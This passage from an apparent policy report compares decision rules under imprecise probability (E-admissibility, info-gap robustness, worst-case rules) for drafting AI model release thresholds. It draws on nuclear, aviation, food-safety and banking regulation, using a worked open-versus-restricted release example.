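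The objection is reasonable if the analyst thinks the higher values are more plausible, but then the plain interval leaves out that belief. With Hill's ranked sets, she could report 52% to 60% with medium confidence and 45% to 65% with high confidence. The narrower range would support a pause if the stakes were low enough for medium confidence to suffice. If she has no view about which values are more plausible, it doesn't matter that most of the interval is above 50%.

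Critics also complain that these rules lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing options as incomparable is one of the purposes of imprecise probabilities. This is a fair defence of maximality and E-admissibility as reports of the evidence. In the release decision, the evidence does not settle whether *p* is above 0.048, and the result "open release or strict access" shows this. Γ-maximin gives a single answer only by adding caution that doesn't come from the evidence. But officials can't carry out both options, so the report has to come with a way to choose between them.

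### Costly sequences of choices

Choosing freely each time can also leave officials worse off. Suppose they have approved strict access, then change their minds before release and approve open release. Later they change back, and rebuilding the access controls loses them one point. Both rules permit each switch, because each option is better for some values of *p*. The officials end up with 5 − 16*p*, one point less than if they had never switched. The delayed version has the same value, and both rules exclude it when all the options are on the list. Elga's pair of bets exposes a similar weakness in both rules.

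Levi answers that someone who expects both decisions should consider them together, and someone unsure whether the second will come can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Officials would therefore compare complete plans. "Approve strict access and keep it" beats "switch and switch back" at every value of *p*, so maximality and E-admissibility exclude the second plan.

Both rules suit this kind of planning. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) note in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* that, under either rule, analysts can work backwards from the last decision without discarding a step that belongs to an acceptable complete plan. Interval dominance and Γ-maximin can discard such steps. Officials still have to stick to the plan, because each switch would look permissible on its own. A written default that they must follow helps here too, because it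 stops them from switching between the surviving options.

### The threshold clause

A clause based on E-admissibility needs a fixed list of options and a default. For the release decision, with no release added to the list at 0 points, it could read:

"An option is permitted if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the assessed interval. If several options are permitted, the most restrictive applies unless the regulator approves another in writing."

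Open release is best at probabilities below 4.8%, strict access between 4.8% and 37.5%, and no release above 37.5%. With the interval from 1% to 30%, strict access applies by default. The regulator may approve open release, but not light restriction or a delay.

If the regulator always follows the default, this clause gives the same results as the Γ-maximin clause, which uses the same two limits. But under the Γ-maximin clause, the regulator cannot approve open release when the upper probability is 30%. Here, that upper probability only makes strict access the default, and the regulator can still approve open release unless there is evidence that the lower probability is above 4.8%.

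## Info-gap robustness

The rules for intervals and credal sets all need an outer limit, such as the 0.30 at the top of the range for *p*, the probability that a model gives attackers real help. In info-gap theory, officials instead start with their best estimate and work out how wrong it could be before an option stops being good enough. The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed the theory, and according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of his work on the reliability of mechanical structures.

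Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, builds an analysis from three parts:

- a best estimate of the unknown quantity;
- a family of sets around that estimate, which widen as a number *h*, the horizon of uncertainty, increases;
- a requirement *r*, the lowest payoff that is still acceptable.

At *h* = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and each wider set contains all the narrower ones. Nobody has to know how large *h* really is. The robustness of an option *d* is the largest horizon at which even the worst case meets the requirement:

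robustness of *d* = max { *h* : payoff of *d* ≥ *r* for every value in the set at *h* }.

Robust satisficing means choosing the option with the greatest robustness. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an outcome that is good enough. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice when the evidence is too thin to maximise expected value.

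### The release decision from a best estimate

Suppose the officials' best estimate of *p* is 0.03 and the error may be up to *h* times that estimate. The set at *h* then runs from 0.03(1 − *h*), or zero if that is negative, up to 0.03(1 + *h*). Every option does worst at the top of the range, so the lowest expected values are

open release: 10 − 100 × 0.03(1 + *h*) = 7 − 3*h*
strict access: 6 − 16 × 0.03(1 + *h*) = 5.52 − 0.48*h*.

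Setting each equal to *r* and solving for *h* gives a robustness of (7 − *r*)/3 for open release and (5.52 − *r*)/0.48 for strict access.

If officials require only that a release be no worse than keeping the model unreleased, *r* is 0. Open release then has a robustness of 2.3 and strict access has a robustness of 11.5. Open release stays acceptable up to a *p* of 0.10, and strict access up to 0.375. The table gives the robustness at other requirements, with the highest acceptable *p* in brackets.

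| Requirement *r* | Open release | Light restriction | Strict access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 (10%) | 4.0 (14.9%) | 11.5 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 1.3 (7%) | 1.8 (8.5%) | 5.3 (18.8%) |
| 5 | 0.67 (5%) | 0.42 (4.3%) | 1.1 (6.3%) |
| 5.5 | 0.50 (4.5%) | 0.06 (3.2%) | 0.04 (3.1%) |

Strict access is the most robust option when *r* is below about 5.24, and open release is the most robust above that. That value is the payoff of both options when *p* is 1/21, the same break-even probability as before. Light restriction is never the most robust.

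An option has zero robustness when officials require the full payoff predicted by the best estimate of *p*. Open release is predicted to earn 7 points if *p* is 0.03, so if officials require 7 points, it falls short if *p* is even slightly higher. Lecture notes from Technion (2025), Ben-Haim's university, put this as "No model performs 'as advertised'". An official who ranks the options by predicted payoff, 7 against 5.52, is therefore comparing payoffs that neither option can be relied on to deliver.

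Ben-Haim's companion measure, opportuneness, accounts for favourable errors. It is the smallest horizon at which an option's best case reaches some much higher payoff *w*. For open release it is (*w* − 7)/3, so a payoff of 8 becomes possible at a horizon of one third, when *p* could be as low as 0.02. Strict access can never reach 8, because its payoff is only 6 even if *p* is zero. The two measures therefore favour different options when *r* is 0. Ben-Haim expects most people to rank options by robustness and use opportuneness for fine-tuning, which seems right for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes.

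### A clause stated as tolerated error

A threshold based on robustness could read:

"The developer may release the model under any arrangement whose expected value is still at least zero if the true probability of real help is ten times the best estimate."

A tenfold error corresponds to *h* = 9. With a best estimate of 3%, the developer has to check each arrangement at 30%. At that probability, strict access and its delayed version pass, and the other two fail.

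Nobody has to claim that *p* can't be above 30%. Besides reporting a pass, the developer can report that strict access would remain acceptable until the estimate was wrong by a factor of 12.5. Readers can then judge whether that margin is enough without redoing the analysis. It will reassure someone who thinks such estimates are often wrong by a factor of five, but not someone who thinks they are often wrong by a factor of fifty.

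The clause amounts to a conventional limit on a single probability, with a tenfold safety margin. Open release passes only if the best estimate is at most 1%, and strict access only if it is at most 3.75%. Info-gap adds a way to derive the limit from the payoffs and an explicit margin, which is an improvement on the EU Code's "appropriate" margin.

The required factor serves much the same purpose as the outer edge did. Testing at ten times 3% gives the same verdicts as an interval with a top of 30%. But an analyst has to justify the top of an interval as a reading of the evidence, while a regulator can set a factor of ten as policy before seeing any estimate. Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that "how robust is robust enough?" is a value judgement that the theory can inform but not make. A drawback of a fixed factor is that it applies the same margin to a risk with decades of data as to one based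 on a guess. The regulator could require a larger factor where the evidence is weaker, much as Hill's ranked sets require more confidence where the stakes are higher.

### A form of maximin

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap theory for years. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proves that it is a special case of maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. This contradicts Ben-Haim's claim that the theory was radically new.

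The proof treats the search for robustness as a game between the official and an opponent called nature. The official chooses an option and a horizon, and nature then chooses the worst value of *p* within that horizon. The official scores *h* if the requirement still holds and zero if it doesn't. Strict access with *h* = 9 scores 9, because the payoff is still positive at *p* = 0.30, the worst value within that horizon. With *h* = 12, nature can choose *p* = 0.39, so the payoff drops to −0.24 and the official scores zero. The best play is strict access with *h* = 11.5, the same as the info-gap answer.

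Ben-Haim replies that the two approaches can lead to different decisions from the same information. Suppose officials believe that *p* is at most 0.06, and they need a payoff of 5.5. At 0.06, open release is worth 4 points and strict access 5.04, so the worst-case rule selects strict access. Neither option guarantees 5.5, but open release delivers it for any *p* up to 0.045 and strict access only up to about 0.031, so robust satisficing selects open release. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer could always describe the choice of open release as maximin by supposing that the officials believed in a narrower range for *p*.

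Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right, because they mean different things by maximin. Sniedovich allows the score in the game to be anything, including the horizon itself, whereas Ben-Haim compares info-gap with maximin on payoffs. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, make the connection more exact without changing the payoffs. If the best worst-case result available at each horizon gets worse as the horizon widens, with no jumps or flat stretches, the most robust option for a given requirement is also the Γ-maximin choice at a matching horizon. In the release decision, a requirement of 1.2 matches *h* = 9, where both methods select strict access, and a requirement of 5.5 matches *h* = 0.5, where both select open release.

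Γ-maximin's choice is always maximal, so under these conditions the most robust option is too. An analyst can therefore find some of the maximal options by varying *r*, but not always all of them. Here she would find open release and strict access but miss light restriction.

When worst-case losses jump, info-gap robustness can rank two options equally even though one is worse. In one of Troffaes and Gosling's counterexamples, the worst-case losses of two options jump by three points at the same horizon, and one option always loses a point more than the other. Both have the same robustness for a requirement that falls within both jumps. Analysts should therefore also compare worst-case payoffs when harm could jump, for instance if a model suddenly becomes able to complete the last missing step of an attack.

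Info-gap's similarity to maximin is not a problem for someone writing a threshold. A regulator can use maximin if a range for *p* is easier to defend than a minimum acceptable result, and info-gap otherwise.

### Searching around a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. Under severe uncertainty the best estimate is, by assumption, poor and probably far from the truth. But the calculation moves outward from that estimate and stops at the first failure, so nothing farther out affects the result. Strict access has a robustness of 11.5 whether the evidence rules out every *p* above 0.40 or leaves open everything up to 1, even though it fails in only a small part of the possible range in the first case and in more than half of it in the second. Sniedovich (2012) equates info-gap robustness with an existing measure, the radius of stability, and considers it incautious to use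 that measure to deal with severe uncertainty.

The ranking can be perverse when failures don't all lie on one side of a cutoff. Suppose a company must choose between two monitoring systems and scores attackers' skill from 0 to 100, with a best estimate of 20. The first system misses attackers who score between 30 and 35, because weaker ones fail unaided and stronger ones attempt things that set off alarms. The second misses everyone above 40. The first system has a robustness of 10 points and the second 20, so the second ranks higher, even though it fails on 60% of the scale and the first on only 5%. That ranking is hard to defend if the estimate of 20 is little better than a guess.

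Changing the estimate can also change the decision. In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides a budget between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% into the first asset. If they are 20 and 20, it puts in 50%. As the estimates shift from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the first asset's share rises from 0% to 100%. Sniedovich concludes that info-gap can't justify searching around an estimate when uncertainty is severe, because there is reason to search there only if the estimate is good, and a good estimate means the uncertainty isn't severe.

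Ben-Haim answers that the analysis isn't local, because the sets usually expand without limit. He grants that a different best guess will usually change the decision, but denies that the analysis therefore assumes the guess is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the guess can be.

The first reply doesn't answer the objection, because even if the sets expand forever, an option's robustness depends only on the sets reached before it first fails. The second reply does answer it for problems like the release decision, where more real help always makes a release worse. Open release fails at every *p* above 0.10 and strict access at every *p* above 0.375, wherever the search begins, so the estimate can't change which is more robust at *r* = 0.

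The starting estimate can still change whether the options pass. Under the tenfold clause, a developer whose expert puts *p* at 1% checks the options at 10%, where open release just passes. If another expert says 10%, the developer must check them at 100%, where even strict access is worth −10. Informed estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of ten. Sniedovich advises repeating the analysis from other starting points, and a clause could require this by applying the factor to the highest estimate that any qualified reviewer defends. That makes the rule more cautious, but it also lets one pessimistic reviewer block a release.

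### The shape of the sets

In the release decision, every option fails only when *p* is too high, so widening the sets in a different way changes the robustness figures but not the ranking. With several unknowns, the ranking can change too. Suppose a company could instead run the model only inside a partner's secure facility, where the remaining danger is theft. The best estimate of the probability of theft is 1%, and the plan stays acceptable up to 4%. If the sets widen in proportion to each estimate, the secure facility is more robust, because its estimate could be too low by a factor of 4, compared with 3.3 for open release. If they widen by equal numbers of percentage points, open release is more robust, because its margin is 7 points, compared with 3 for the secure facility.

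Info-gap theory does not determine which widening is correct. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) lists several standard kinds of set and notes that the choice depends on the case, with few formal constraints. That choice alone can determine the decision. In Ben-Haim's portfolio example, the assets have equal estimated values, so the most robust investment depends only on the table of numbers that gives the sets their shape. If one of two unrelated assets is rated four times as steady as the other in that table, it receives 80% of the money.

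A clause about "a tenfold error" must also specify which quantity is in error. In the earlier three-factor risk model, the best estimate of yearly risk was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the true risk could be about three times the estimate before it reached a limit of 10⁻⁴. But the risk would also reach that limit if each factor were 47% higher than its estimate. To tolerate a tenfold error in every factor at once, the estimate of yearly risk would have to be 10⁻⁷.

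A worry related to the question of shape is that robustness tacitly relies on probabilities, because preferring the option that survives more possibilities looks like treating those possibilities as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this concern about Robust Decision Making, a related method that uses large numbers of simulated futures, though they think it may be answerable. Ben-Haim (2011), in *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences*, answers it for info-gap. He points out that an even distribution would justify the preference, but so would infinitely many others, and nobody has to believe in any particular one. He adds that choosing the more robust option is reasonable even for someone who has no probabilities, but admits that he is appealing to common sense here and has no proof.

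His answer works well for comparing open release with strict access. At *r* = 0, strict access is acceptable wherever open release is, so it is at least as likely to be acceptable under every distribution. His answer works less well for comparing open release with the secure facility, because each succeeds in some cases where the other fails. Ranking those two plans means deciding how a doubling of the theft risk compares with a doubling of *p*, which is very like judging a probability.

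### The choice of the requirement

Ben-Haim treats *r* as a free parameter and expects people to choose its value after seeing how much robustness it leaves them. Troffaes and Gosling's main example shows how much the resulting plan depends on that value. Inspectors must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250 with an unknown infection rate. If they will accept an expected cost of up to 500,000 units, the most robust plan tests 2 animals and tolerates an infection rate of about 2 in 10,000. If they will accept up to 4 million, it tests 13 and tolerates about 22 in 10,000.

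The more demanding requirement leads to less testing, because testing costs money and leaves less room under a tight budget. A more demanding requirement also favors the less cautious option in the release decision. Raising *r* from 0 to 5.5 shifts the choice from strict access to open release, because open release still yields 5.5 when *p* is 4.5%, while strict access does so only up to about 3.1%. A company could exploit this by insisting on ambitious benefits.

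Robustness also does not measure how badly an option fails. At *r* = 5.5, both options fall short if *p* is 0.30, but strict access is still worth 1.2 points while open release is worth −20. Someone who needs a fixed sum to stay in business may not care about that difference, but a regulator guarding against catastrophe has to.

For AI thresholds, *r* should therefore describe the worst result society will tolerate, not the benefit anyone hopes for, and the regulator should set it before the developer reports an estimate. Officials can then use benefits to choose among the options that pass. In the release decision, strict access and its delayed version both pass the tenfold clause at *r* = 0, so officials can choose strict access without the delay, which has the higher payoff at the best estimate.

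## Nuclear and aviation regulators

US nuclear regulators compare a mean estimate of risk with their limits, and aviation regulators compare an average probability per flight-hour with theirs. Neither uses a credal set or any formal rule for imprecise probabilities. But both expect the estimate to be wrong, so they also test it against rival models or require designs that stay safe even if part of the calculation is mistaken. Some of these precautions work much like an upper-end clause or a worst-case rule.

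### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s nobody could calculate the probability of a reactor accident, so engineers imagined severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about them and designed plants to cope. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the first full attempt to calculate that probability in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent, and that the safety official Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

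The study traced each possible accident forward from its first event, such as a burst pipe, and traced each safety system's failure back to the faults that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that route leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes gave a core-melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

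The NRC then asked a panel of critics, defenders and newcomers to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had ignored operators' ability to improvise, which raised the figure, and had probably underestimated failures with a shared cause, which lowered it. The panel was certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

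There was too little operating experience to test the study's estimate well. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the yearly probability of a melt is constant, then at 95% confidence that record rules out only probabilities above about 1%, which is 200 times that estimate.

In the industry's reply, the Science Applications report *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. Defenders and critics disagreed about the central figure but agreed that the range was too narrow. A limit applied to the upper end of that range would have relied on the part of the study that reviewers trusted least. In a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC said it no longer considered the overall estimate reliable.

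Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts with too little data state the limits of their knowledge and give only bounds, without pressure to produce a number. They also valued the study's ranking of accidents more than its totals. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk, and they complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island six months after their report, when a valve stuck open and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

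### From safety goals to working limits

Officials proposed numerical limits before anyone could check whether a plant met them. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the idea to a British proposal in 1967. In 1973, two years before the Reactor Safety Study, US regulatory staff suggested limiting serious accidents to less than one per million reactor-years.

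After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk. Its goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that the frequency was much lower, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore set a separate limit on the chance that a melt leads to a large release of radioactivity. In a later version, that chance had to be below 1 in 10. A plant that meets both has a release frequency of at most 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and no single step in the argument has to establish a number that small.

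The NRC's safety goals have not changed since it adopted them in 1986. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to the local risk of death from cancer. Industry guidance for new reactor types expresses these as annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for death from cancer. The NRC chose to compare mean estimates with the goals, but warned that using a mean does not remove the need to understand the uncertainties behind it.

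In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It told its staff to use its safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, while each plant had to comply with the regulations.

Staff also needed limits that were easier to apply than a resident's risk of death. They settled on limits for the frequency of core damage and of a large early release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect approach for AI and cite US nuclear regulators as a rare example of it.

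A derived limit can fail to match the goal it serves. In 1986 the NRC also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up after concluding in 1993 that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. A capability threshold for AI could also end up too strict or too lax, so whoever sets one should check it against the original risk limit from time to time.

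### How the NRC handles doubt about a model

The working limits appear in the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a 2018 guide for operators who want to change an approved plant, for instance by testing some valves less often. The operator calculates how much the change would raise the two frequencies.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's response |
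|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, normally without a calculation of total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total release frequency below 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

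The figures to compare with these limits are means, and the guide separates three reasons why a mean may be wrong.

Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs such as the failure rate of a pump. Analysts give each input a distribution and carry it through the calculation. They must account for inputs that share the same unknown value. Treating the failure rates of two identical pumps as independent makes the calculated mean too low, as treating the two attack steps that relied on the same AI skill as independent did.

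Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how something works, such as how the seals on a coolant pump behave when they lose cooling. The NRC asks the operator to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. Suppose the operator's preferred model gives an increase in core damage frequency of 4 in a million, and another model gives 8 in a million. Both are in the middle band, so the choice of model doesn't matter. If a third model gives 20 in a million, the operator has to explain why that model doesn't apply to the plant, or might instead offer extra safeguards or monitoring.

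This is the closest the guide comes to an imprecise-probability rule. In effect, the operator calculates a mean under each model and checks that even the highest is within the limit, which is an upper-end clause applied to a short list of models. But the list is much narrower than a credal set, because an alternative counts as reasonable only if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. The NRC doesn't want an exhaustive search and asks only that the results "generally" stay in the right band.

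Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the analysis leaves out. The NRC accepts that nobody can measure these properly and gives the influence of a plant's management as an example. An operator can extend the analysis, apply a stricter limit, or argue that the missing risks are too small to matter. It can also design the change to avoid affecting parts of the plant that the analysis omits, so the decision doesn't depend on the unknown risks. The NRC's NUREG-1855 guidance gives more detailed methods for all three kinds of uncertainty.

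Operators must also preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. A change that weakens one layer too much is unacceptable even if the calculated risk barely rises, because the calculation can't include failures that nobody has foreseen.

The NRC describes the lines between the bands as intentionally blurry. Its reviewers examine a proposal more closely as it nears a line, and they may approve one that is slightly over. Operators who approve their own changes don't have that discretion. If the figures exceed the limits, they must send the case to the NRC. Likewise, an AI company that decides on its own releases needs an exact limit more than a regulator does, because nobody else judges the borderline cases.

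### Seismic expert panels

Earthquakes are the NRC's main example of a risk with several well-developed rival models. Large earthquakes near any one plant are rare, and seismologists disagree about which faults are active and how the ground transmits shaking.

In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee set out a procedure for such cases, which the NRC adopted and later revised. Some experts, called proponents, argue for a particular model. Others, called evaluators, have to set aside their own favourite and assess all the available data and models. The evaluators then build a distribution that represents the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, without voting or having to agree on one model. The centre is the best-supported view, the body is where most of the weight lies, and the range includes less likely views that a competent expert could still defend.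 A separate panel checks that the evaluators have included every defensible view and justified their weights.

The range of defensible views closely resembles a credal set, but the weights combine those views into a single distribution. The mean of that distribution can depend heavily on the weight given to the most pessimistic model, as it did for the analyst with two risk models. The NRC acknowledges that such weights are subjective, and it wants operators to understand how much each assumption affects the result, even when the calculation already includes the weights.

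An AI regulator could use only the first half of this procedure. A panel could agree on which risk models are defensible, and the threshold could apply to the highest of their estimates. Nobody would have to defend the models' weights, but the result would depend on whether the most pessimistic model belonged on the list.

### Britain's two limits

A nuclear operator whose risk falls between the British limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year must make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have long taken this to mean that the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The duty still applies below the lower limit, though the regulator won't normally press for further measures.

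The middle zone is defined by the level of risk, not by uncertainty about it, so a risk known to be exactly 1 in 100,000 falls inside it. But the zone is so wide that the whole range of an imprecise estimate often fits within it. If analysts put a risk somewhere between 3 in a million and 3 in 100,000, the operator has to look for further improvements whichever value is right. A range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 crosses the upper limit, so the two limits alone don't determine what the operator must do.

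The test of gross disproportion also allows for error in the probability estimate. Suppose a measure would halve the yearly probability of a £20 billion accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The expected saving is £100,000 a year, or £3 million over 30 years. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the operator must adopt the measure at any cost up to £30 million. The measure would be worth that much if the accident were ten times as likely as estimated. The factor works like a tenfold safety margin on the probability, although it is stated as a limit on cost. It gives the operator no guidance if the probability could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

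### One in a billion per flight-hour

US aviation guidance from 1988 set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each failure condition that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The figure comes from the accident record of an earlier generation of airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours. About a tenth of those accidents resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and divided the total equally among them.

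The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each just met the limit, the total probability would be 3 in 10 million, three times what the regulators intended. A limit for each AI misuse scenario would likewise allow more total risk if the list of scenarios grew.

No manufacturer can test for a probability this small. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 67 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability by combining failure rates they can measure. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and only the loss of both in the same hour is dangerous, the probability of losing both is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if just 1% of one channel's failures also disable the other, the probability is at least one in 10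 million, a hundred times the limit.

The design rules guard against this kind of mistake. An aircraft must be able to survive any single failure, however improbable the manufacturer believes it to be, so showing that a part fails only once in 10 billion hours doesn't exempt that part. European regulations stated this explicitly for years before the US Federal Aviation Administration added it to its system-safety rule in 2024.

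In imprecise-probability terms, the rule treats the upper probability of each single failure as 1, so it resembles maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. But the rule covers only single failures. For combinations of failures, manufacturers calculate an ordinary average probability and compare it with the limit.

The bar also depends on judging correctly which failures are catastrophic. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS could push the nose down based on a signal from one sensor. Boeing had rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, so it did not apply the bar. False activations contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

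Software gets different treatment because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. The industry's standards require more rigorous development and testing where an error would be more dangerous, but they don't treat meeting those requirements as evidence of any particular failure rate.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

The history of reactor limits supports setting numbers for AI before the methods are mature. US staff proposed a limit in 1973, the first full calculation followed in 1975, and reviewers rejected its error bands in 1978. The NRC adopted goals in 1986 but did not publish the first version of its guide to using risk estimates in plant changes until 1998. Officials used the numbers to compare accidents and judge their own regulations long before the numbers affected decisions about individual plants. An AI limit could serve the same purpose at first. This history fits Koessler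 and colleagues' advice that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.

The history gives less reason to expect that AI risk estimates will become reliable soon. Reactor analysts could collect failure rates for pumps and valves and apply what they learned to plants that ran for decades. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and developers replace it within months. The NRC also treats its methods as provisional when the technology changes. In August 2026, it reissued its guidance on judging risk assessments for new reactor types, still for trial use, more than four years after the first trial version.

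The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, also lets applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The Breakthrough Institute objects in *Part 53* that the rule gives no single standard of what is safe enough. AI developers already choose their own thresholds, so nuclear regulation is now a precedent for that practice as well as for setting one limit for everyone.

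Deliberate attacks are another difference between AI and nuclear power. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 trial goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Attackers are the main subject of many AI risk models, including SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, so a threshold that left them out would miss much of the risk it is meant to limit. An AI model is also much more like flight software than like a pump, and for flight software the aviation industry relies on rules about development instead of a failure probability.

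The NRC's test of alternative models would also need a change. It admits only alternatives that the technical community broadly accepts, and hardly any AI risk model has that status. A developer who applied the test literally might find nothing to compare its own model with. A panel of the seismic kind could supply the list instead. A clause for AI might then read:

"The developer may release the model only if the mean estimate of yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000 under every risk model that an independent panel considers defensible, and if no failure of a single safeguard, however unlikely, could lead to a catastrophe."

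The first condition is an upper-end clause. The second needs no probability, but it is still hard to meet because the safeguards must be independent. If a filter on requests and a monitor on answers both use the same language model, one disguised request may get past both, so the developer should count them as a single safeguard.

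## Food, environmental, climate and financial regulators

Public bodies outside the nuclear and aviation industries use probability ranges, cautious upper estimates and lists of scenarios, but they rarely mention credal sets. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) comes closest to using them, because its guidance recommends probability ranges and bounds. Bank rules contain a measure that is mathematically a worst case over a set of distributions, although regulators did not adopt it for that reason.

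| Case | Status | How it deals with uncertainty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA's uncertainty guidance | Official guidance, mandatory for EFSA's own assessments | Probability ranges and bounds | In one case, a finding of no health concern and no call for more animal studies |
| US cleanup of the Hudson River | Binding limits, with guidance on the estimates | High-end estimates and simulation | Dredging |
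| UN climate panel's scales | Guidance for authors | Probability ranges and a separate confidence rating | No decision of its own |
| Colorado River study | Government study | Thousands of simulated futures | No plan chosen |
| Thames Estuary 2100 | Official plan | Regular monitoring and movable deadlines | Earlier deadlines |
| Info-gap studies | Research | Tolerated error in a best estimate | No known adoption by a regulator |
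| Basel expected shortfall | International standard, binding where national law adopts it | Average of the worst losses, which only resembles a credal-set rule | Capital requirements |
| US bank stress tests | Binding on large banks | Prescribed scenarios without probabilities | Capital requirements |

### European food safety

EFSA assesses risks in food, and the European Commission and national governments decide what to do about them. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires assessors to identify the uncertainties and report their combined effect, and leaves officials to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The guidance applies to every EFSA assessment, but assessors can choose among its methods.

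Assessors who can't give an exact probability may pick a range from a standard scale. On this scale, "likely" means 66–90%, "very unlikely" means 5–10% and "almost impossible" means 0–1%. They can also combine ranges or use one that isn't on the scale. If they can't rule out any part of the scale, they have to report the answer as inconclusive.

In this guidance, a range means that the assessor's probability would fall inside it if she took more time to work it out. A credal set can also represent Levi's other case, in which the evidence supports no definite probability. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

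The scale would not show whether a risk is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. Its lowest band, "almost impossible", includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, so if an AI developer put a catastrophe in that band, its probability could be far above or far below the limit.

When a law requires a plain answer such as "safe", Benford and colleagues advise assessors and officials to agree beforehand on what probability is close enough to certainty. If they settle on 95%, a 97% probability of safety counts as "safe" and an 80% probability is inconclusive. Assessors must also list any uncertainty they can't quantify, without calling it "minor" or "negligible", because those words would imply they had some idea of its size.

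The guidance recommends probability bounds analysis as one option for calculations. In its example, the concentration of a chemical in food has less than a 10% chance of exceeding one level, and consumption of the food has less than a 5% chance of exceeding another. Intake of the chemical therefore has less than a 15% chance of exceeding the product of the two levels.

### Traces of an old industrial chemical

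EFSA used this method for polychlorinated naphthalenes, which manufacturers once put in cable insulation and wood preservatives. These chemicals persist in the environment and reach people through fish, eggs, milk and other foods. *Risks for animal and human health* (Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the forms with six chlorine atoms because data on the others were too sparse.

The assessment compares the amount people consume with a reference dose that had an effect in rats, 0.05 mg (50 million picograms) per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing the reference dose by human exposure gives the margin of exposure, and a larger margin is safer.

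Exposure was uncertain because the food samples came from only three countries and left out many foods. Three experts each gave an amount that they were 95% sure the true high-end exposure would not exceed. Their answers, which covered breast-fed infants, the most exposed group, were 500, 800 and 900 picograms per kilogram a day. At 900, the margin of exposure is about 55,600.

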